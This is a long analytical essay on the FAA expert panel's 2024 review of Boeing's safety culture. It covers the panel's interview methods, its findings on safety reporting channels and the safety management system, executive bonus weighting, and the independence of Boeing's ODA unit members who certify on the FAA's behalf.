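The panel sent every request through two contacts whom Boeing appointed, and Boeing also arranged the logistics of the interviews. The panel did not explain who chose the interviewees or how, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were typical of Boeing's workforce. Some interviewees said that Boeing's legal department had briefed them beforehand. The panel did not report what the lawyers told them, and such a briefing may be harmless. Some panel members felt that employees treated the interviews as an audit, even though each interview began with a statement that the panel was very interested in their perspective.

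These arrangements probably made Boeing look better. A mechanic who has just heard from the company's lawyers has more reason to play down a problem than to invent one, so the criticism the panel still heard is more credible. The confusion it found about Boeing's safety programmes is also more credible, because a company is unlikely to coach its employees to sound confused.

Other pressures worked in the opposite direction. Employees with a grievance may have talked more freely than contented ones, and some panel members arrived with strong views about Boeing. De Luis lost his sister on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the FAA included him at Cantwell's urging, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*. He had also worked as an aerospace engineer for 40 years, and he had only one of the panel's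 24 votes. None of the members from the airlines, the engine makers or the FAA attached a dissent, which makes it less likely that he or the unions slanted the report.

Boeing did not contest the report when it was published. It said in a statement to The Air Current that it had "transparently supported" the review and would learn from the findings.

### "Many", "some" and "a majority"

The panel rarely attached a number to what it heard. It found that "many" employees did not demonstrate knowledge of Boeing's safety culture efforts, "some" unit members reported changes in how their managers behaved, and "a majority" of employees lacked "skillful awareness" of two components of safety culture. It did not define that term or say how large the majority was.

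De Luis acknowledged in the Senate that the panel was "not empowered to conduct a statistically significant, all-encompassing review", and that his accounts of employees who believed they had lost a pay rise for speaking up were anecdotes. Section 103 does not mention a survey of the workforce, but the panel could have counted the answers it already had.

Tracy Dillinger, who runs NASA's safety culture programme, told the same hearing that 95% of respondents to one survey did not know who Boeing's chief of safety was. She did not name the survey or say how many people responded, and the figure would be much stronger evidence if it came from 4,000 employees than from 40. Since she could state the figure publicly, confidentiality is unlikely to explain why the panel published none like it.

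The panel did not describe how it selected the Boeing employees it interviewed, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the interview results. Suppose it had picked 200 employees at random and 60% of them could not explain how to report a hazard. The margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, so the true share in the workforce would probably lie between 53% and 67%. If the panel had split the same 200 people evenly among six sites, the margin at each site would be about 17 points, and an apparent difference between two factories could easily be chance. The panel's statements about variation between sites are therefore less secure than its statements about the company as a whole.

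The panel's evidence is stronger on whether a problem existed than on how common it was. For example, one copy of a written procedure can establish that managers are allowed to investigate complaints from employees whose pay they set, and a few interviews can show that people worry about this. To establish how often managers punish employees for complaining, the panel would have needed personnel records and a way to compare people who complained with similar people who did not.

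Claims about causes need even more evidence. The panel wrote that human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, had lost influence at Boeing because of reorganisation, decentralisation, downsizing and the relocation of the company's headquarters. The Air Current called this one of the most sweeping conclusions in five years of official reports on Boeing. Yet the panel cited only a 1983 article about the earlier period, and offered no data to separate the effects of the four causes or to show that they, and not something else, caused the decline. The panel's experienced members may well have been right, but readers of the report have little means to check.

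### Agreement between sources

The best reason to trust the panel is that different kinds of evidence led it to the same conclusion. When it examined whether employees understood Boeing's SMS, for example, the document team found that the company had reissued its main SMS manual between 2022 and 2023 and described the changes only as a "Major Rewrite". Interviewees were confused by the terms, and many employees in the union surveys didn't show knowledge of the SMS or its purpose. A slanted questionnaire could not have produced the vague note in the manual. The agreement between the union surveys and the interviews is weaker evidence, because both drew on the same workforce and some interviewees belonged to the unions.

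The lack of dissent also lends the findings some support, because a finding needed only ten votes to be included in the report. De Luis described the group as diverse and at times unruly, and credited the co-chairs with bringing it to a consensus. But the members all relied on the same documents and interviews, so their agreement is good evidence that the report describes this material fairly, but weaker evidence that the material was representative.

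### Do safety culture scores predict accidents?

Even if the panel had run a large, careful survey of its own, the results might not have revealed anything about the risk of another crash. Questionnaires measure what psychologists usually call safety climate, the perceptions of safety that employees share at a given time. Safety culture also includes habits and assumptions that people may not notice in themselves, which is one reason to observe and interview them as well.

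Safety climate scores have some connection with accidents. In *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) combined the results of many earlier studies and found that, of the personal and situational factors they examined, a work group's safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. They also found that, among the topics such questionnaires cover, employees' view of management's commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries.

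This supports the panel's decision to ask whether employees believed what Boeing's management told them about safety, but it doesn't provide a way to convert their answers into a probability of a crash. The research mostly concerns injuries at work, such as falls from platforms, which are common enough for researchers to compare many workplaces. Airliner crashes are rare, and a design flaw may kill passengers years after the engineers who worked on the design answered a survey. There are also too few airliner manufacturers to compare usefully.

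By 2023, Boeing had been through two crashes and a 20-month grounding. Any lack of confidence among employees in its safety programmes may have been partly a result of those events, not only a sign of further trouble.

Interviews can help explain why employees behave as they do. A survey or a count of reports can easily show that few people use a reporting channel, but an hour's conversation can reveal that they avoid it because they doubt it is anonymous, which gives the company something specific to fix. However, an interviewer can confuse knowing the vocabulary with good practice. A mechanic may never have heard the term "just culture" and still work for a supervisor who treats honest mistakes fairly. The panel recognized this problem, noting that some employees could identify daily activities that fitted the components even though they did not know the concepts well.

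### Finding 7 and outside assessment

The panel acknowledged the main limit of its method in Finding 7, which does not describe Boeing itself. It wrote that it had assessed Boeing's safety culture "primarily through qualitative methods" and knew that others used quantitative ones. It added that government agencies and private companies had successfully used safety culture assessments to get results they could act on.

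The panel then recommended that Boeing dedicate and develop the resources for periodic and thorough safety culture assessments (Recommendation 13) and engage external professional organisations to conduct them alongside the company's own assessors (Recommendation 14). The FAA later agreed with all the panel's recommendations, according to the agency's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

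Regular assessments would be more useful than a single review, because a company that asks the same questions every year can see whether the answers improve. But the panel did not suggest how often Boeing should repeat them, which questions it should keep constant, or whether it should publish the results or give them to the FAA. An assessor hired by Boeing may hesitate to embarrass the company, particularly if Boeing alone decides who sees the findings. The panel's report also gives no baseline figures, so if a later survey found that 40% of employees distrusted the reporting system, nobody could tell from the report whether that was an improvement.

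## What did the panel find about Boeing's safety culture?

The summary of the panel's February 2024 report for the FAA describes a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and its workers, and Koenig (2024) began the Associated Press's story on the report with it. The disconnect isn't one of the 27 numbered findings, and no recommendation deals with it directly. The findings do describe problems that help explain it, such as reporting channels that employees did not trust.

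Javier de Luis, the panel member from MIT, described the disconnect to the Senate Commerce Committee that April. He said employees hear that safety is the top priority but see that this is true only while they meet their production milestones. They also hear that they should speak up, but they get little feedback when they do, and those who persist may lose out when managers decide on raises and transfers. De Luis said the panel heard this complaint at almost every level and site it visited.

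He also quoted Boeing's finance chief, Brian West, who had told investors after the door plug accident that for years the company "prioritized the movement of the airplane through the factory over getting it done right". West had little reason to exaggerate Boeing's faults to investors, so his statement is good evidence about priorities in the factories, though he wasn't talking about how managers treat employees who complain.

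Since 2021 Boeing had promoted "Seek, Speak & Listen", a set of habits in which employees seek out other views, speak up about concerns and listen to each other. The panel observed that Boeing paid attention to speaking but little or none to seeking or listening. It based this partly on its own dealings with Boeing, which asked the panel few questions even though several members ran safety management systems at airlines and could have offered advice. This is weak evidence, because a company under a review ordered by Congress may have good legal reasons to say little.

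### Programmes that employees did not know

Many of the employees in the panel's interviews and the union surveys did not show knowledge of Boeing's safety culture programme, its purpose or its procedures (Finding 1). The panel reached almost the same finding about the SMS (Finding 8).

Boeing had concentrated on two of the five components of safety culture, "just culture" and "reporting culture." Most interviewees still lacked "skillful awareness" of those two, and they were less able to give examples of the other three from their daily work (Finding 2). Boeing's SMS policy explicitly named only "just culture" and left readers to infer the other four.

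Boeing had also changed the meaning of informed culture, which for Reason depends on what managers know about errors. Boeing's documents described it mainly as employees' duty to complete training and managers' duty to make it available. A factory could meet that description even if its managers didn't know how many defects it was shipping.

The panel recommended that Boeing explain safety culture in the language each group of workers uses, measure awareness at each site, and reduce the differences between sites such as Renton, Everett, Charleston and Seal Beach. It also called for regular surveys, with leaders tracking each corrective action until it was complete. Tracking matters most, because employees who answer a survey and see nothing change have another reason to doubt the company.

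### How a report could get lost

The panel could not identify a clear and consistent channel for reporting safety concerns in Boeing's airliner business (Finding 5). Boeing's main SMS document listed Speak Up, the online portal, as a preferred method. But employees did not know which of several systems to use or when, and still thought of Speak Up as new four years after its launch. They preferred to tell their manager instead.

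Some employees also distrusted the portal's anonymity. Boeing's website describes Speak Up as a confidential channel, which means that someone knows who made a report and promises to protect the name. An employee who expected anonymity, with nobody knowing the name, may feel deceived. The panel told Boeing to "enhance and better explain" the anonymity, but did not describe how the portal handled names.

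Boeing said in its safety report for 2023 that employees had submitted twice as many reports through Speak Up as in the year before. This is some evidence against the panel's gloomier view. The increase could reflect greater trust, but it could also reflect better publicity or more problems, and most concerns may still have gone to managers.

Telling a manager about a safety concern is often sensible, because a manager knows the work and can act within minutes. The panel accepted that this method may be effective, but it could not verify whether anyone recorded these concerns and resolved them systematically, and it found that managers did not consistently enter them into the SMS (Finding 6). It recommended a process that would require managers to document and track informal reports and assess the risk.

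Managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also be assigned to investigate safety reports, including reports from their own chain of command (Finding 4). This made some employees hesitate to report. The panel did not count how often managers investigated their own staff, but the possibility alone can discourage reporting. The panel recommended an investigation process independent enough for employees to trust that nobody would retaliate against them.

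Suppose a technician sealing a fuel tank notices that sealant from a new batch takes longer than usual to set. In Washington state, she may be able to report it through an Aviation Safety Action Program, a confidential and non-punitive reporting scheme that Boeing runs there with the machinists' union and the FAA. Not every Boeing site has such an agreement for all its workers (Finding 3). If hers doesn't, and she isn't sure whether slow sealant is a safety concern, a quality problem or just an annoyance, she may not know which reporting system to use and may give up.

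If she tells her manager, he swaps the batch for an older one and the work continues. He has solved the problem at her station, so he writes nothing down. The following week, a team at another factory opens sealant from the same batch and has no record of the problem.

If she uses Speak Up instead, there is a record. But Boeing might give the investigation to a manager above her who approved the sealant and will help decide her next raise. Suppose he investigates fairly, asks the supplier for test results and finds that the batch meets its specification. He closes the case, and nobody tells her. She can't tell whether anyone investigated her report, so she may keep it to herself the next time something seems odd.

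As in this example, a company can lose reports through ordinary gaps in its routines even when everyone acts in good faith and no manager punishes or silences anyone. The panel addressed several of these gaps by recommending clear guidance on which system to use, timely feedback to the person who reported, openness about the results of investigations, and an Aviation Safety Action Program at every Boeing site.

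### Why a system that met the standards fell short in use

Boeing's written procedures for its safety management system (SMS) reflected the ICAO and FAA frameworks. The panel thought this was part of the problem, because Boeing seemed to have written dozens of documents and presentations mainly to show compliance, and an ordinary employee could not learn from them what to do.

Boeing's manuals set out the duties of people with specific safety management system (SMS) jobs. Boeing only implied a role for most other employees and contractors, mainly in documents about general conduct. The panel was not aware of any document that translated the top-level requirements into the terms people use in a factory or a design office. Boeing's main SMS document correctly said that the SMS supports a positive safety culture, and later that safety culture is a foundation of the SMS, but these descriptions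 give a mechanic little help.

The documents also kept changing. Boeing had published all of its governing SMS documents since 2020 and revised some of them during the review. It labeled one revision of the main manual only "Major Rewrite" and marked no individual changes, so readers had to compare the two versions line by line to see what was different. The panel concluded that the volume, complexity and constant revision of the documents confused employees and delayed the SMS (Finding 10). It recommended simpler documents and urged Boeing to draw on the unions' knowledge in writing them. The unions had two seats on the panel, but the advice is still good because their members have to use the documents.

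The panel welcomed changes to Boeing's annual training course, which was academic in 2021, became more personal in 2022 and used realistic scenarios in 2023. But Boeing judged the course's success by how many employees completed it and did not measure their competence. If all 100 people in a department finished the course but only 40 could say afterwards where to report a hazard, Boeing's figures would still show 100%.

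According to Finding 9, Boeing had concentrated on safety risk management and, to some extent, safety policy. It had done less on the other two pillars of an SMS, safety assurance and safety promotion. Without assurance, a company may identify a risk, choose a control and never learn that the control has failed. The panel recommended that Boeing "mature all pillars of SMS", which is so general that Boeing could claim progress after almost any change.

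#### The older safety system

Boeing also kept its earlier safety processes, which employees often called Safety Review Board activities, running alongside the SMS. Its documents presented the SMS as the overarching programme but kept the older activities separate, and employees told the panel that the SMS was not supposed to disrupt them. Boeing had held this position since at least 2009, when it told the FAA that its main concern about SMS rules was that they should not "undo or disrupt effective, efficient safety systems in place today".

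One argument for that caution is that flying on airliners had become very safe under the older methods, and a company that dismantles a working process before its replacement is ready creates a new hazard. But running both can cause confusion. The panel could not tell Boeing's older tracking methods from its SMS measures, and few employees and only some managers knew how the measures differed (Finding 12). If one team records a cracked bracket in the old system and another records a similar crack in the SMS, neither set of data shows a pattern.

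The panel recommended that Boeing identify where existing procedures met or overlapped with the SMS and plan how to resolve conflicts between them, but it did not tell Boeing to scrap the older system. It also wanted Boeing to check that its performance indicators measured something useful and to tailor them to each worksite.

Employees in every discipline doubted that the SMS would last (Finding 13). The panel blamed slow or absent feedback, and said Boeing's policy of leaving its older processes unchanged made the SMS harder to sustain. Such doubts can contribute to a programme's failure, because employees who expect it to disappear have little reason to learn its terms.

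#### Business decisions

Boeing had detailed procedures for using its SMS to evaluate product safety decisions. It also provided evidence that it used the SMS for some business decisions, but it had no detailed procedure for determining which business decisions affected safety or how to evaluate them (Finding 14).

When Boeing wants to change the shape of a bracket in the wing, engineers identify what could go wrong, estimate the risk and decide on controls. Offering early retirement to its most experienced inspectors to cut costs may affect safety far more, but Boeing has no written rule for deciding whether such an offer needs a safety review.

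This is arguably the most important gap the panel found in the SMS. If the panel was right about why human factors declined at Boeing, the causes were all business decisions of a kind that Boeing still had no procedure for in 2023. The panel recommended that Boeing write one but did not propose a test for which decisions it should cover. Such a test would be hard to write, since nearly every decision about staff, suppliers or production rates has some connection to safety.

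### Product safety in executives' pay

Executives' pay is a more measurable guide to a company's priorities. The panel examined the 2022 annual bonus using Boeing's *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023), which the company sent to shareholders before their annual meeting. Boeing multiplied each executive's target bonus by a company score and then by a score for individual performance. Financial results made up 75% of the company score, and five operational goals made up the other 25%.

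Each operational goal was therefore worth 5 percentage points. Boeing met three of the five and missed its targets for employee safety and quality, so the operational part came to 15 points. The total score for executives of the airliner business was 116%, so the other 101 points came from financial results.

| Part of the 2022 company score, airliner business | Points |
|---|---|
| Financial results | 101 |
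| Product safety | 5 |
| Climate | 5 |
| Equity, diversity and inclusion | 5 |
| Employee safety | 0 |
| Quality | 0 |
| Total | 116 |

Product safety accounted for a third of the operational part and 5 of the 116 points overall, or about 4% of the bonus. Stan Deal, who ran the airliner business, had a target bonus of $1.5 million and received $1.74 million, about $75,000 of which came from the product safety goal.

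The goal was also weak. It tracked whether Boeing developed design practices and engineering tools and created technical boards and councils. These may eventually make aircraft safer, but executives could earn the full 5 points in a year when Boeing missed its target for reducing rework, which means fixing work that was not done right the first time in the factory.

The 4% figure leaves out some other incentives. Boeing's board considered safety in each executive's individual score, and quality and product safety overlap. Executives also had to complete SMS training to receive their long-term awards. Those awards were much larger than the annual bonuses, but no stated share of them depended on product safety performance. The $75,000 is about 1% of Deal's bonus and his $5.6 million long-term target for 2022 combined.

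Under the formula, excellent financial results could also contribute as many as 175 points toward a bonus, while all five operational goals together could contribute no more than 25. An executive would therefore have had little to gain under the formula from stopping a production line for a safety check. The panel included this arithmetic in its observations but made no recommendation about executives' pay, perhaps because it could not find 18 votes for one or because it considered pay a matter for the board.

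For 2023, Boeing merged the separate product safety component into a broader "stability" goal. *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (Dunshee, 2024) reports larger changes after the door plug accident. Operational results would make up 60% of the 2024 company score for the airliner business, and all the operational measures would concern quality and safety. One of them was the delivery of 737 MAX aircraft built before 2023, which sounds more like a delivery target than a quality or safety measure.

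Boeing also made part of its executives' long-term pay depend on completing two tasks by the end of 2024. The company had to survey employees on how well established the SMS was, and set limits that determine when an aircraft needs a safety risk assessment before it can move further through production. Executives would lose 25% of that part of their pay if the company finished late, or all of it if the delay went beyond 2025. This is a serious penalty, but executives would lose nothing if the survey results were bad.

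The board cut that year's long-term awards by about 22%, matching the fall in Boeing's share price between the accident and the award date. In a later filing, Boeing said that Dave Calhoun, its chief executive at the time of the accident, received no annual bonus for 2024, and that the average payout to its most senior executives was 14% of target. According to Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026), a single company-wide score has determined bonuses for executives and much of the workforce since 2025.

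### From "top priority" to "foundation"

In August 2023, Boeing changed its SMS policy to call safety "our foundation" instead of "our top priority". It kept that wording when it revised the policy again in March 2025 (Boeing, 2025).

In another section of the 2020 Act, Congress had told the FAA to require manufacturers to adopt a code of ethics clarifying that safety is "the organization's highest priority". The FAA put those words into a draft rule in January 2023, and seven months later Boeing removed a very similar phrase from its own policy. The removal broke no rule, because the FAA's rule was still a draft and concerned a code of ethics, not this policy.

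Under a policy that ranks safety first, an engineer who wants to delay a delivery can tell a manager that safety comes before the schedule. That argument is harder to win under the new wording, which calls safety the foundation, because the manager can agree and still insist on the delivery date. The new wording can be defended on the grounds that companies often reorder their priorities, while a foundation is supposed to stay fixed. The panel recorded the change without saying whether it approved.

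### Pilots and human factors

Boeing employs pilots who test its aircraft and advise on their design. When no pilot had a seat on the company's highest decision-making bodies, pilots' views reached those bodies "neither directly nor consistently" (Finding 23). Some interviewees said that whether anyone listened to pilots depended on who held the executive posts. Others were concerned that the chief pilot did not have the same authority as the chief engineer. Since 2019 all of Boeing's engineers had reported up to the chief engineer, who reported directly to the chief executive.

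The panel also could not find a written instruction that would ensure a proper response to pilots' safety concerns regardless of who was in charge (Finding 24). It recommended giving the top pilot more authority and creating a formal process for concerns from flight and test crews. Managers at the appropriate level would have to answer each concern promptly, and the FAA could ask to see the whole exchange. This is one of the panel's most precise recommendations, and an outsider could easily check whether Boeing had carried it out.

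Human factors specialists had also lost influence. When Boeing developed the 757 and 767, these specialists worked closely with pilots, engineers and product support staff in the Seattle area, and the panel called the resulting work on flight decks the "gold standard" of its time. By 2023 Boeing was trying to rebuild that expertise, and its senior leaders said they intended to make human factors a separate, high-priority technical discipline (Finding 26).

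Boeing also intended to make human factors a "design practice", its term for a written standard on one subject, with a board of experts who enforce it and must approve any exception. A team that wanted to leave out a cockpit warning, for example, might first have to persuade the human factors board. The panel urged Boeing to move faster and to have academics and industry experts help check whether the new discipline worked.

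This is relevant to the 737 MAX because the safety of MCAS depended partly on how quickly pilots understood what it was doing. Najmedin Meshkati, another panel member, told the Senate Commerce Committee that pilots are both the first and the last layer of defence against a catastrophic failure. Designers who rely on that defence need to know what pilots can do under pressure, and pilots and human factors specialists are best placed to tell them.

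### What the panel praised, and how Boeing replied

The only entirely positive finding on culture and the SMS is about Boeing's SMS Champions Program (Finding 11). The company teaches SMS principles to groups of employees, who then share them in their own work areas. The panel recommended extending the programme to every site, and in interviews its members encouraged executives to adopt it. The programme addresses a weakness the panel found elsewhere, because a colleague who knows the job can explain how a general principle applies to the next task. The panel gave no evidence that employees in areas with champions understood the SMS better.

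The panel also credited Boeing with employing a safety culture expert to work with its leaders. But it mostly praised Boeing for activities, such as starting programmes or improving courses, rather than for results, because Boeing often had no measure of them.

Responding to the report, Boeing told CNN that it had "taken important steps to foster a safety culture" but that there was "more work to do", according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. The statement also quoted Calhoun, who urged "all teammates to use their voices to speak up". But employees often didn't know which channel to use, and they didn't always hear what happened to the reports they had already made.

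## What did the panel find about Boeing employees who certify on the FAA's behalf?

More than 1,000 Boeing employees, called unit members, inspect parts and finished aircraft, approve designs, witness tests and do related administrative work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing decides their pay and next assignments.

Boeing responded to this conflict of interest mainly by reorganising in 2021, separating the people who run the ODA from the design engineers and business units whose work the ODA unit checks. The panel concluded that the change had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, and that Boeing's messages to staff about independence were effective. But it found that managers could still retaliate, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking" (the order in which a company would lay people off). The panel thought this affected how well unit members could do their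 delegated work.

### What counts as interference

Under the 2020 Act, a supervisor at a manufacturer of large aircraft can face a civil penalty for interfering with a unit member's delegated work. The definition of interference in the U.S. Code covers two kinds of pressure:

- "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to improperly influence or prejudice the unit member's work;
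- duties outside the ODA unit that conflict with the delegated work.

Any supervisor in the company can break this rule, not only the unit member's own manager. That matters because a quarter of the respondents to Boeing's 2016 survey had felt pressure from outside their reporting line. According to Elias, the survey also identified pressure from heavy workloads and uncertainty about unit members' dual roles. The rule on conflicting duties could cover some of this, since it applies even if nobody meant to influence the unit member.

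The words "blatant or egregious" leave out quieter ways for a manager to punish an awkward unit member, such as a poor pay rise or an unwanted transfer. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference with ODA Unit Members (UM)* (2022), a policy notice that took effect six months before the panel first met, partly closed this gap. Under the notice, interference includes reprisal, such as changing a unit member's pay, duties, work location or employment status because that person reported interference or considered reporting it. The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) repeated this wording. That notice expired in September 2025, but a newer FAA order also includes policies against interference, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook*.

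The FAA's examples of reprisal concern people who complain about interference, but a unit member may instead be punished for a decision about an aircraft. For example, an engineer might refuse to approve the wiring near a fuel tank because the test report is incomplete. The table applies the Act and the FAA's notices to what might happen next.

| What happens after she refuses | Definition in the 2020 Act | FAA's notices |
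|---|---|---|
| A manager threatens to ruin her career if the delivery is late | Interference | Interference |
| Boeing also makes her responsible for the wiring team's deadline | Interference if the two duties conflict, whatever Boeing intended | Interference if the two duties conflict |
| She reports the threat, and her manager gives her a smaller pay rise for doing so | Doubtful, because a quiet decision about pay may not be "blatant or egregious" | Interference, as a reprisal |
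| She reports nothing, and her manager gives her a smaller pay rise for refusing to sign | Doubtful, for the same reason | Arguable, but not among the FAA's examples of reprisal |
| Her manager moves her to another aircraft programme and cites a staff shortage | Doubtful | Interference if the real reason was a complaint |
| Her manager becomes cold and stops asking for her advice | Probably not interference | Probably not interference |

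Several of these answers depend on why the manager acted, which is hard to prove. If the engineer gets a 2% rise in a year when her group averages 4%, her manager can attribute it to her ordinary work, and she can't see her colleagues' appraisals to check. Boeing could look for a pattern by taking the unit members who had refused to sign or had complained, and comparing their pay rises and furlough rankings with those of similar colleagues. The panel recommended clear policies and a transparent way to settle disputes about retaliation, but it did not suggest this comparison or propose who should set unit members' pay.

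Congress also required unit members to report interference to an office that Boeing designates, which investigates and sends the results to the FAA. The FAA's policy lets unit members contact the agency directly as well, but the agency may then ask Boeing to investigate. Under the 2024 notice, Boeing had to tell the FAA about a complaint within two business days. It then had 30 days to investigate and 15 to report. The FAA's oversight team had 30 days to propose a response, a separate FAA review team had another 30 to check it, and the oversight team had 15 more to inform Boeing. The process could take up to about four months, and the policy did not require Boeing to give the unit member a different supervisor during that time.

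The separate review team, which the FAA created in September 2023, was a useful addition because it checked whether the facts supported a finding that no interference had occurred. But in 2024 the FAA removed a requirement that companies fully investigate any unreported interference revealed by their annual anonymous survey of unit members. The agency called the requirement an error. There was a practical reason to drop it, since a company can hardly investigate an allegation without a name, date or project. However, unit members who are too afraid to complain openly are the people an anonymous survey can best reach.

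### A new structure that existed partly on paper

The new reporting lines had not taken full effect when the panel examined them, two years after Boeing announced the reorganisation. Some engineers in the ODA unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones (Finding 19). None of the written procedures that the panel reviewed explained how work should proceed under the new structure. They still described the old one, so engineers who followed them would have gone back to the managers Boeing was trying to separate them from.

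Company supervisors also took part in the yearly audit of engineering unit members (Finding 20). The FAA requires Boeing to conduct this audit, which evaluates how each engineer performs delegated work. Boeing involved people from inside and outside the ODA unit, including the company supervisor who had authority over the engineer's pay and career. That supervisor may know the engineer's work well, so their opinion could be useful. But a manager whose project the engineer has delayed may see good judgement as poor performance. The panel asked Boeing and the FAA to consider whether removing people from outside the ODA unit would protect engineers better, but it did not recommend removing them outright.

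The panel found that unit members who raised safety concerns or made decisions unfavourable to the company still risked limited career growth or other harm, despite the reorganisation and Boeing's training on interference (Finding 16). Some members said that their leaders had treated them differently after they raised concerns, or that they had received new assignments they had not requested. The panel again gave no numbers, and some of these reassignments may have been routine, but a colleague who hears about one may still decide not to complain.

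The rules against interference made some employees hesitate to discuss compliance with unit members, and some unit members who weren't performing delegated work hesitated too. Some people saw heated discussions about whether a design complied as interference.

The panel recommended that Boeing explain that unit members can mentor colleagues and help them develop evidence of compliance without this counting as undue influence. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a planned test will prove that a door latch is strong enough. An experienced unit member could tell her that the test needs a higher load. If they avoid the conversation because it might look like undue influence, she runs the wrong test and has to repeat it. The panel's advice is good, though a unit member who has helped to shape the evidence may find it harder to reject later.

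The panel also recommended that Boeing look for problems to correct even when its investigation of a complaint does not confirm interference. This is one of the panel's more useful proposals, because interference is defined so narrowly that an investigator can correctly reject a complaint about a manager who is making a unit member's job harder.

#### No figures to show whether the reforms worked

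The panel acknowledged that Boeing had taken "many measures" to help its ODA unit make sound decisions, but Boeing provided no figures on their effects when the panel asked (Finding 17). The panel concluded that Boeing was not actively monitoring whether the measures worked. Panel members could not determine what the measures had achieved, or answer Congress's question about how far Boeing had instilled a commitment to safety in the people who supported the ODA.

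In Boeing's 2016 survey, almost 40% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. If Boeing had asked unit members the same questions in 2023, a fall to, say, 15% would have been good evidence of progress, provided that a similar share replied. A result close to 40% would have suggested that the new structure had changed little.

The FAA's 2022 policy required the annual anonymous survey about unreported interference. But companies had three months to propose changes to their manuals, and the FAA aimed to approve them within six months, by March 2023, so Boeing may have had at most one round of answers during the panel's review. The timing might excuse a lack of survey results, but it is a poor excuse for having no other measure of the 2021 reorganisation.

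### Fewer experienced people to do the work

The panel judged that Boeing had enough unit members at the time, with suitable facilities and support, but it was concerned that their level of experience had declined as senior staff left or retired during the pandemic. Boeing had introduced incentive pay and other measures to attract and keep unit members. But interviewees told the panel that experienced people were still leaving without being replaced, and that the efforts to retain them were ineffective or came too late (Finding 18).

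Unit members take a long time to train, so the panel warned that Boeing would need a better supply of them to maintain or expand its production rates. As senior engineers take on more delegated work, they have less time to teach others. The panel thought this could lead to poorer first drafts of certification plans and test documents, which would give the remaining experts more to correct. It did not claim that the shortage had already interfered with delegated work. A shortage could also make unit members less independent, because a newcomer may find it harder than a veteran to refuse a signature that a senior manager wants.

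Unit members outside Boeing's main factories at Renton and Everett, both in Washington state, felt less supported by the ODA's managers (Finding 21). Some engineers outside the Washington area felt isolated when making decisions and had little organised mentoring. Isolation is a particular problem in this job because a unit member who doubts a design needs to ask someone who understands the rules and has no stake in the delivery date. At a distant site, the nearest experienced colleague may work for the project under review. The panel recommended better communication and consistent support at every site but set no standard, such as a minimum number of experienced engineers at each.

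### What the panel found at the FAA

The FAA's actions may also cause unit members to lose confidence. FAA staff described cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled a decision made by a unit member and the FAA team that oversees the ODA (Finding 22). The managers had not consulted either of them.

In a case like this, a unit member might refuse to accept a design, perhaps at some risk to her career, and the FAA's engineers might agree with her. If Boeing then takes the dispute to a senior FAA manager who accepts the design, she has annoyed her employer without changing the outcome, and both she and the FAA's engineers have less reason to object next time.

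The finding relies on accounts from FAA personnel, and the panel did not give the number of cases, their dates or the technical issues. A senior manager may sometimes be right to overrule a specialist. The panel recommended only that managers consult the FAA's oversight team before deciding a disputed question. Managers could still side with Boeing, but they would have to hear the objections first. The panel did not recommend that they also consult the unit member or record their reasons, which would have made the decision easier to examine later.

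The panel found that unit members and FAA staff generally worked well together, but that this sometimes led the FAA to ask too much of unit members (Finding 25). FAA staff had asked them about safety problems on aircraft in service, Boeing's control of its suppliers, its quality oversight, and decisions about parts that did not match the approved design. These subjects were outside the unit members' delegated work, and answering questions about them was the job of Boeing or the FAA.

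If unit members become the FAA's informants on everything at Boeing, their colleagues may stop talking to them, and they need those conversations to judge whether a design complies. A regulator should want to know about defective parts, but the FAA's 2022 policy already told its oversight teams to take questions about Boeing's programmes, schedules and corrective actions to the managers of the ODA. The U.S. Code also prevents Boeing and the FAA from forbidding unit members to talk to the agency. Unit members can therefore volunteer a concern about a supplier, but the panel recommended that FAA staff not pressure them to do so.

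The panel also doubted that the FAA could effectively oversee manufacturers' SMS as the rules expanded to cover them (Finding 15). It recommended that the agency publish a plan for preparing its engineers and inspectors, and agree with industry on clear measures of a successful SMS. It also told the FAA to foster an effective safety culture, much as it had advised Boeing. FAA employees said the agency was losing experienced staff from its oversight of Boeing's ODA, and the panel recommended programmes to retain such staff.

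### Can delegated certification be independent?

Supporters of delegation argue that the FAA could not do the work itself. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on an air-travel blog, compares roughly 400 FAA certification engineers with 40,000 to 45,000 engineers at Boeing, and argues that the manufacturer has the expertise. This exaggerates the gap, because most of Boeing's engineers design aircraft and don't certify them. Boeing's ODA unit is a better comparison. It has more than 1,000 members, and though not all of them are engineers, the unit is still large compared with the FAA's certification workforce.

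Replacing the unit would be expensive. Elias put the budget of the FAA's certification service at about $260 million in 2021, for a staff of about 1,350, or roughly $190,000 per employee. At that rate, 1,000 more people would cost about $190 million a year and increase the budget by almost three quarters. The true cost might be lower, because many unit members also do other work for Boeing. But the FAA would have to find people with the right experience in an industry already short of them, and many of the best candidates would be working at Boeing.

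The FAA argues that delegation frees its staff for safety-critical work. This is persuasive only if the agency can tell which work is safety-critical, but it delegated the certification of MCAS without fully understanding how the system worked.

Some newer evidence supports delegation. Beginning in September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) reported that over eight months the two had produced comparable findings about production quality, and it returned the task fully to Boeing in July 2026. This is a sensible test, and the panel had nothing like it. But the FAA's announcement included no figures, and Boeing had a strong incentive to do well while the agency was deciding. The test also concerned the final check on finished aircraft, so it provides little evidence about whether an engineer can reject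 a new design when a launch date depends on it.

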